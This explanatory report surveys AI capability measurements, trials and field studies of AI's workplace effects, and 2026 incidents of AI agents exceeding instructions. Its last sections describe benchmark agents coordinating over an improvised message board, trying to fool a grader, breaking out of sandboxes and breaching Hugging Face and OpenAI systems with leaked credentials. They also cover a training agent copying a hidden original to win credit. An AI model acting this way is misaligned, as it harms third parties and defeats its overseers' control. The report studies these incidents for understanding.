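The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. On Epoch's figures, the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, faster than before. The 17-point rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra took 13 months, which is only slightly faster than that rate, so publicly known models show little sign of a further acceleration.

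The index and the time horizon show similar rates of improvement. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months, close to the estimates above. But the two measures test some of the same things, so their agreement doesn't show that either tracks performance on ordinary work.

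Scores on single benchmarks have risen faster. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, and it soon solved the last problem no AI had solved, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch then declared the benchmark saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish good models from better ones.

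ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out how to solve unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that no model available at its launch in March 2026 scored above 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in September. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness (the software that passes information between the model and the puzzle). OpenAI had designed some of the features that helped Astra manage its memory. The Foundation uses the 63% score to compare Astra with other models. It does not claim that Astra is AGI, and Gary Marcus disputed that it is.

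Benchmarks can also be wrong. TIME's *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* cited SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which the top score had risen from 4.4% to about 72% in a year, as evidence of remarkable progress. A later OpenAI audit, in February 2026, found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which can make them look better than they are. Of 138 problems that models often failed, the audit found that at least 59% had tests that rejected correct answers, which can make models look worse. Epoch also had to correct FrontierMath after finding errors that affected 42% of its problems.

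### How agents do on real research tasks

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published success rates for tasks their own researchers had given to AI agents, which gave outsiders a better way to check the benchmarks. Technology writer Ramez Naam estimates from these data that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure already accounts for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates from the Epoch index are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

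Part of this gap arises because METR measures how long a newcomer takes, and an expert might be up to ten times faster. If that accounts for a factor of ten, the rest of the gap at OpenAI is about threefold. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If he is right, adding a few doublings to the forecast is no longer enough to answer a sceptic.

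OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, estimates that between March and October agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March, so at these low success rates, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months.

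Both findings can be true if agents' occasional successes on hard tasks are increasing much faster than their reliability on easy ones. The slower gain in reliability would matter a lot to a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised, but less to one that can run 20 attempts and pick the best. OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the human times itself. Its researchers may also have given agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

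### AI doing AI research

The most important measurement for judging whether existential risk is distant is how much AI speeds up AI research, because faster research brings every later milestone closer. Anthropic said in 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, and people still supervised that work. The amount of code a model writes is a poor guide to progress, because a person may still have had the ideas.

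OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. In October its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs, but only 25% of writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

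METR's 5 November report on Anthropic tried to measure AI's effect on progress itself. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but stressed how uncertain that share is. On that estimate, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate.

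Outsiders have little chance to check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The reason is understandable, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement. METR doesn't accept payment from the companies for its work, though they give it access to their models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR's team had some disagreements about the findings.

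METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Their finding could be consistent with METR's finding about training, since companies also spend on staff and experiments. The Epoch index has grown steadily, which supports Naam's point about catching up, but it leaves out unreleased models.

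According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's staff said that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. This is the largest number in the report, but also the weakest. METR gave the staff's answers very little weight because they had replied to informal polls without much thought, and because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company equally.

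Anthropic's threshold for taking stronger precautions is the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic denied in its August risk report that it had reached this point. METR's estimate for October is close to the threshold, and its uncertainty range includes values on both sides. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. McCandlish says only that AI is speeding up the research and it is hard to say exactly how much.

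Even a lasting doubling of research speed would fall short of an intelligence explosion. Suppose AGI is 20 years away at the old rate of progress. If research stays twice as fast, AGI arrives in 10 years. If the speed-up itself doubles every year, from 2 to 4 to 8 and so on, AGI arrives in less than three and a half years. The second case requires research gains to keep producing larger research gains, the condition Eth and Davidson write as r above 1. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it wasn't confident in the answer.

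Tests of AI working alone have had more modest results. In July 2026, METR compared agents with volunteers who compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models could spend up to $10,000 a run. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real gain. The agents were better value than people only on budgets of $3,300 or less. These results fit what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI mostly helps researchers rather than replacing them. Newer models might do better.

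### Does the intelligence explosion lack evidence?

Mohamed El Louadi, who teaches management at the University of Tunis, argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) that nothing resembling an intelligence explosion has ever happened. He points out that no AI system has improved itself for a sustained period without human direction, and that people devised every major advance between 2023 and 2025. He also argues that if AI were automating its own progress, each advance should cost less, but costs have risen.

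His first point still largely held a year later. METR found AI assisting with development, but no system that develops its successor alone. But the absence of such a system is not evidence that nobody is building one, and the partial automation METR describes is what people would expect to see first.

El Louadi's two main charts don't support his argument. The first shows smooth progress with no sudden acceleration, but he calculated it from the growth of computing power, using a formula that converts computing power smoothly into performance. It would look smooth whatever AI systems had contributed. The second shows research spending rising while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But scores can't exceed 100%, so gains shrink as models approach the top, even if their abilities are growing faster than ever.

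### LeCun's objection to language models

Yann LeCun accepts that machines will one day match people but thinks language models are the wrong route, a view he repeated to the French outlet Alliancy in September 2026. One of his older arguments is that errors compound because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, and the model cannot recover, an answer of n tokens has a (1 − e)^n chance of staying correct. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 5,000 tokens would stay correct less than 1% of the time.

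LeCun's argument assumes that a model can't recover from its errors. Kwa and colleagues found that one of the main reasons horizons grew was that models had become better at adapting to their mistakes. A programming agent can run its code, see the error and try again. Horizons could hardly have grown from minutes to hours if his formula described how agents work, although errors still seem to accumulate on long tasks.

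LeCun argues more broadly that text contains only a small part of what people and animals learn by watching the physical world and acting in it. Teenagers can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice because they already know how objects move. LeCun wants AI that learns a similar model of the world and plans by predicting the results of its actions. METR's chart can't show whether he is right, because nearly all of its tasks are done on a computer.

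LeCun may therefore be right about robots even if dangerous AI is not far off. Carlsmith's argument depends on AI being skilled at science, strategy, engineering and persuasion, and much of that work is not physical. If language models can automate enough AI research, they might also help people find the different method that LeCun believes is necessary. His objection is strongest against forecasts that AI will soon be able to do every job.

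### What follows for distance, a plateau and the risk

People have announced a plateau before. In November 2024 OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever suggested that making models larger no longer brought proportional gains, and reports of similar trouble at Google and Anthropic led to many articles saying that AI progress had stalled. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, which beat earlier records on several hard tests. The sceptics had a point about making models larger, but companies found another way to improve them, reinforcement learning. Gains from reinforcement learning could also run out, particularly in work that nobody can check quickly.

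Measurements up to November 2026 show no sign of a general plateau, and some abilities have improved faster than predicted. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's time horizon at an estimated 15 to 40 minutes when it solves problems without writing out its reasoning. The same researchers' earlier median forecast was seven minutes by 2028. A better score doesn't always mean a more useful product, though. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz judges OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to be intelligent but worse than its predecessor in many practical ways.

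It is much harder to say whether progress is speeding up. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale on which each extra point means the same amount of ability, as each degree does on a thermometer. A steady gain of 14 points a year on the Epoch index is linear, but the rule of thumb above converts the same progress into a time horizon that grows more than sixfold a year, which is exponential. OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, but this too is only an indirect measure of ability. Lewis's objection weakens the evidence against a plateau less, because if models stopped improving, their scores would stop rising on any scale that still had room for higher scores.

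The claim that existential risk is distant is therefore weaker than it was when Ng spoke of centuries. Agents do hours of technical work that nobody could have given to a machine in 2023, and AI is probably speeding up AI research. A sceptic can still reasonably argue that the risk is decades away rather than years, because reliability and judgement have improved less than performance on tasks a program can check. That argument would be considerably weaker if agents began to produce useful research plans, or if OpenAI's 80% horizon started to grow as quickly as METR's.

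None of these measurements changes the odds of catastrophe much. They bear mainly on Carlsmith's first premise, that systems with the relevant abilities become feasible, and even complete certainty about it would raise his overall figure only from 5.1% to 7.9%. A larger change would require new estimates for the later premises, such as how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power. Two models that finish the same tasks have the same time horizon, even if only one of them would take power given the chance.

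## Trials and field studies of AI's effects so far

Benchmark scores measure what a model can do on a test, but not what changes when people use it. Researchers have studied those changes by running randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets AI or who reads a warning about it, and by following companies as their staff took up new tools.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five news items about existential risks, some read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, others read about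 AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

Reading the items about existential risk raised AI's perceived ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but had no consistent effect on concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple hypotheses. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. Participants still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

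This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias. But a survey that shows people a few headlines can't show what years of news coverage would do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments also don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It is harder for a legislature to draft bills on two issues at once than for a person to worry about both.

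### Experienced programmers were slower with AI

For the best-known trial of AI at work, METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on the large open-source projects in the trial (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Each programmer listed tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

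The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Outside experts had predicted even larger savings, 39% among economists and 38% among machine-learning researchers.

Screen recordings showed that programmers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: the programmers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complicated, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked the programmers' unwritten knowledge. Most of these would matter less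 to someone starting a small project from scratch, and Becker and colleagues warn against concluding that AI slows programmers down in general.

METR (2026) published a follow-up in February with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits took 4% less. At the returning group's average, a task that takes an hour without AI would take about 49 minutes with it, compared with about 71 minutes at the average for all 16 programmers in the first trial. However, both new confidence intervals include no effect, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning group and from 15% less to 9% more for the recruits.

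METR considers the new data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. The missing tasks are the ones on which AI would have helped most, so METR thinks the true time saved was probably larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

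The gap between what people believed and what happened may be more useful than the 19% itself. It is the main reason to doubt claims such as the one by Anthropic's staff that an internal model made them 12 times as productive. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. The median estimate of how much more valuable their work had become was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. The lowest estimates came from METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

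AI can speed up work more than it adds value, partly because people use it for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, though the project hardly needed one. METR (2026) cites an estimate that Claude cuts the time for individual tasks by 80% but raises total output by only about 17%, and METR thinks even this is probably too high.

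### Novices in a biology laboratory

A common fear is that AI will help untrained people make biological weapons. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of this in a biology laboratory. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

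The main outcome the researchers had registered in advance was completing the core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with AI had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. The clearest was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it.

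With only nine successes in total, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The confidence interval for the main outcome runs from about a quarter of the success rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the tasks in a statistical model. Its best estimate was that people with AI succeeded at 1.4 times the rate of those without it on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this after seeing the results, so the estimate is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. They also found that people with AI got further through the procedures even when they did not finish.

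The trial is evidence against the idea that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn a beginner into a virologist, though it doesn't prove that AI gives no help. It is also the closest thing to an experiment on Eric Xing's objection that biology is much harder in practice than stories about AI-made viruses suggest. Participants in both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model. Unlike the programmers in METR's trial, those with AI became less impressed by it as the weeks went on, perhaps because dead cells made their failures obvious.

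The trial did not test what a trained scientist could do with AI, or what an AI could do with an automated laboratory. Participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so working alone would have been harder for them. Even a successful biological attack might fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

Experts overestimated the benefits of AI in both trials. Biologists and superforecasters had predicted that 27% of the novices with AI would complete the core sequence, about five times the actual figure. On benchmarks, forecasters have more often underestimated AI, as when they expected it not to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad until the 2030s. Two trials are too few to establish a rule, but forecasters seem more likely to underestimate AI's performance on tests than its usefulness in practice.

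### More code, but not much more software

Studies at companies cover far more people, but staff usually choose when to start using AI. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) is an exception because it combined randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Among 4,867 programmers, those with access to a tool that suggested the next piece of code completed 26% more tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The tool was much simpler than today's agents.

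*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for others to check and add to the product. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. By April 2026 the average had risen from 21 pull requests per engineer a month to 44.

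AI did not cause all of that. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and estimated a gain of 46%. Two stricter methods gave estimates of about 14% and 18%. Neither was clearly different from zero, though both probably understate a benefit that grows with practice. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept rising over the following months. The gain was much larger in code projects started since 2022 than in older ones, where it was too small to distinguish from chance. This fits METR's finding that AI performed poorly in large, mature projects.

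The share of the company's pull requests that a human reviewed also fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Programmers did not undo changes more often, so quality did not drop suddenly, but that measure would miss many slower problems. People gave up part of the checking within a year because they could not keep up with it, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to earn such responsibility gradually. This is only one company, and its mistakes are unlikely to kill anyone, but a hospital or a power company under similar pressure might be tempted to do the same.

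In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work, and compared each with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of AI tools made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes) and worked on about 50% more projects, but put out only 30% more releases (finished versions that users can install). In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

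Their explanation is that a product needs several stages of work, and that people still have to do some of them. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for someone to review and release it. A simplified version with one human stage shows how much this matters:

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

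A is the work that AI speeds up, H is the human effort at the next stage, and both start at 1. The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity of 0.25, and the equal weights are only for illustration. Doubling A raises output by 21%, but even unlimited A raises it by only 26%, because the people at the next stage can do no more than before. This limit disappears if AI can do their work too.

Demirer and colleagues could not measure software that companies build for their own use, and they could judge quality only from ratings and downloads. People may also need time to discover new apps.

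### Adoption and returns across companies

Fewer companies use AI than the publicity suggests, but the number is growing. The US Census Bureau regularly surveys a large sample of businesses, and the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, as the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026. The survey covers firms of every size and counts any use of AI, so the figures show little about how much work firms do with it.

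*The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), reports that 40% of organisations with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* notes that the survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026. It adds that the figures were much lower within any single part of a business: 12% in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

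Thirty-seven percent of respondents said AI had any effect on their organisation's earnings, close to the figure for the year before. Organisations were using more AI, but they were not yet more likely to report a financial effect. These answers are the respondents' own impressions, and METR's trial is a reason to be careful with those. Companies may also have trouble separating AI's effect from everything else that changed that year.

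*The GenAI Divide*, published by MIT's NANDA project in July 2025, claimed that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Newspapers repeated the figure widely, and people who expect a crash still often cite it. It was based on interviews at 52 organisations, answers from 153 business leaders and a review of about 300 publicly announced AI projects, none of which is a random sample.

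The calculation is a bigger problem than the sample, because the 95% includes all the organisations that never tried a task-specific AI tool. About 60% of the organisations had looked at such tools, 20% had tried one out, and 5% had put one into regular use with a marked and lasting benefit. About one in four of those that ran a trial therefore succeeded (5% ÷ 20%), which is not a bad rate for new business software. The figure also leaves out ordinary chatbots, although the same report said that staff at more than 90% of the companies used personal AI accounts for work. NANDA develops technology for networks of AI agents, and the report recommended tools of that kind, so NANDA had a reason to stress the failure of existing ones.

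McKinsey's survey gives a better idea of the scale. In it, 63% of respondents did not report an effect on earnings, so even if none of them had seen one, the share would be well below 95%. This is still a worry for investors. AI companies' revenue has grown quickly, but their customers won't keep paying more each year for something that never improves their results.

### How quickly the results age

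The programmers in METR's trial mostly used Claude models from before the summer of 2025. The better of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had about a twelfth of the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which had just come out when METR published its follow-up in February 2026. METR measured the 19% slowdown with tools that few professional programmers still use in late 2026.

The biology trial ended on 22 August 2025, and its results appeared almost exactly six months later. If time horizons double every four months, the newest models at publication could handle software tasks nearly three times as long as the newest models could when the trial ended. Software tasks are a poor guide to laboratory skills, so a repeat of the trial would not necessarily find a large effect, but nobody can assume the old result still holds. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst that current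 AI could do.

Results about people probably stay valid longer. Programmers can misjudge how much a new model helps them as easily as they misjudged an old one, and a reader's concern about bias doesn't depend on which model is newest. But some trials are becoming harder to run. METR could not find enough programmers willing to give up AI for half their tasks, and recruiting will get harder as more people come to rely on AI.

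### Which dangers depend on wide adoption

The field studies support the view of AI as a normal technology. A company that wanted to double its programmers' output, and could spend freely on AI, still took ten months to do it. In the wider software market, large gains in coding have led to only small gains in finished products. The studies also support the worry that the returns will come too late for investors who have already paid for the data centres.

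How much slow adoption lowers existential risk depends on the kind of catastrophe. Some kinds could happen only if AI were used almost everywhere. People might gradually hand over so many decisions that they could no longer regain control, or an AI might need people until machines could run the whole economy. Slow adoption delays both and gives people more time to notice problems.

Other routes to catastrophe need only a few systems. An AI would not need manufacturers to start using agents in order to copy itself across the internet, help a small group make a weapon, or take over research inside the company that built it. The Census figure of 22% is almost no guide to how much AI companies use their own products.

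The evidence about bottlenecks also applies inside AI companies. If AI research works like the software projects that Demirer and colleagues studied, faster coding will speed it up only modestly while people still have to choose the experiments and judge the results. Models failed to design useful evaluations for METR, which suggests that people are not yet easy to replace in those tasks. A company that did replace them could speed up its research sharply while most other businesses were still running their first trials of AI.

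## Incidents in which AI systems exceeded their instructions

In the trials and workplaces that researchers have studied, AI mostly did what people asked, though not always well. In 2026, some AI agents did things nobody had asked for. In the most serious case, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Researchers had previously shown misbehaviour in scenarios built to provoke it, but nobody was trying to provoke the break-in.

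### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its agents could hack. Each agent was given a program with a known weakness and had to exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the most the agents could do. It ran them in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that should have kept them off the internet and away from each other.

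Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other.

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On 8 July, agents that were stuck discovered they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. One wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and by 13 July about 1,200 of them had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.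 About 95% of the agents in the attack used a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale to the public.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted those flags and received perfect scores, because OpenAI checked only the flags. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that a grader would also read the record of their actions and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. They spent the next few days trying to fool that grader.

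The work was surprisingly well organised. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some recipients passed parts of theirs on to other agents. Some agents ran experiments whose results would help the group, even though this was likely to ruin their own scores. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that people had accidentally exposed online, and the next day agents got into the company's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been using the message board for at least four hours before it began. The participants' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but expected it to help the group. At least one agent refused to take part.

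METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked, and hoped to do so from records of earlier tests on Hugging Face. OpenAI says more simply that they were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR's explanation fits the evidence better, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution to find.

The agents gained administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's systems less than 13 hours after running their first commands on one of its servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

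### How OpenAI found out

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI's own chronology supports this. Agents in training had been leaving each other notes since May, and around 26 May an internal team saw an agent doing this and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

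On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic crashed the package store. Investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI replaced the store, blocked the route the agents had used and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had found another route. The managers responsible for security incidents had not understood that the agents were communicating.

OpenAI did not stop the attack. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. On 16 July the company announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems,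 companies say*, Hugging Face had also reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible.

OpenAI's alarms went off again on 19 July, when agents were breaking into its own infrastructure. Some of these agents used a different research model and had regained administrator access with keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. The next day OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and realised the two companies were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI made the attack public on 21 July.

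OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that it had rewarded similar behaviour. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it exactly and received full credit. During at least one of the training runs behind the research model, agents probed systems outside their task more and more often. OpenAI had also taught its models to cooperate through an official tool, and some had learned to improvise their own channels when the tool was off.

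### Other breaches in 2026

Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. One of the models, Mythos 5, had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

The UK's AI Security Institute has also published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents in its cybersecurity tests. METR notes that other companies' agents have set up improvised message boards too. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later said incidents involving the Institute and the testing company Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face breach. If so, agents have exceeded their permitted limits in several unrelated tests, which makes it harder to attribute all the incidents to one faulty setup.

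Raw Story's *Scorn as rogue AI bots hit Trump agencies* (2026) relays a New York Times report that OpenAI's agents tampered with websites of the Education Department, the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission that summer. OpenAI did not find out until much later. The Associated Press wrote that the agents had "probed" government sites, which could be much less serious than tampering.

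### The November outages

Between 12 and 17 November, a series of failures disrupted email, flights, banking and Apple's services, and some officials and commentators blamed AI. NDTV Profit's *Six Days, Four Major Outages* collects the organisations' explanations, and Gulf News' *Microsoft reveals how July software bug triggered global outage* adds details from Microsoft's preliminary report. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) found that only one recent outage, at the National Security Agency (NSA), had been explicitly and publicly tied to AI.

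| Outage | Explanation given | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | A software defect from July, which heavy traffic and reduced capacity exposed | Microsoft ruled out AI agents |
| Federal Aviation Administration | A flood of data from two sites, with no underlying cause announced | None confirmed |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug in the bank's own hardware | Disputed |
| Apple | An internal update | None confirmed |
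| NSA internal communications | Work to patch a security flaw | AI had helped to find the flaw |

The bank failures are the hardest case. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner who linked the NSA and banking failures to botched patches for flaws that AI had discovered. It also cites a report that bank chief executives had told Congress much the same. JPMorgan Chase's public statement mentions only a bug. Both accounts could be true, since a rushed patch can introduce a bug, but the bank has not publicly confirmed that a patch was the cause.

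*Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin as believing that superintelligence caused the failures. But according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Drops New Chaos Theory After Speaking to ‘One Guy’*, Mullin was repeating what one person in the technology industry had told him, and he also said the incidents were unrelated.

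So there is no confirmed case of an AI agent causing one of these outages. At the NSA, and perhaps at the banks, AI found flaws faster than people could safely repair them. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn’t Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* argues that these repairs may have prevented much worse attacks. That is plausible, but either way the outages are poor evidence about misalignment. They are more relevant to whether society can absorb the effects of AI as quickly as Narayanan and Kapoor hope.

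### Two readings of the breaches

People who fear misalignment see the Hugging Face breach as an early, small version of what theorists predicted. Hundreds of agents pursued a goal their developer did not intend, outside the limits it had set. Their goal, a test score, had nothing to do with power, but they still acquired credentials, computing resources, allies and ways to falsify records because these were useful.

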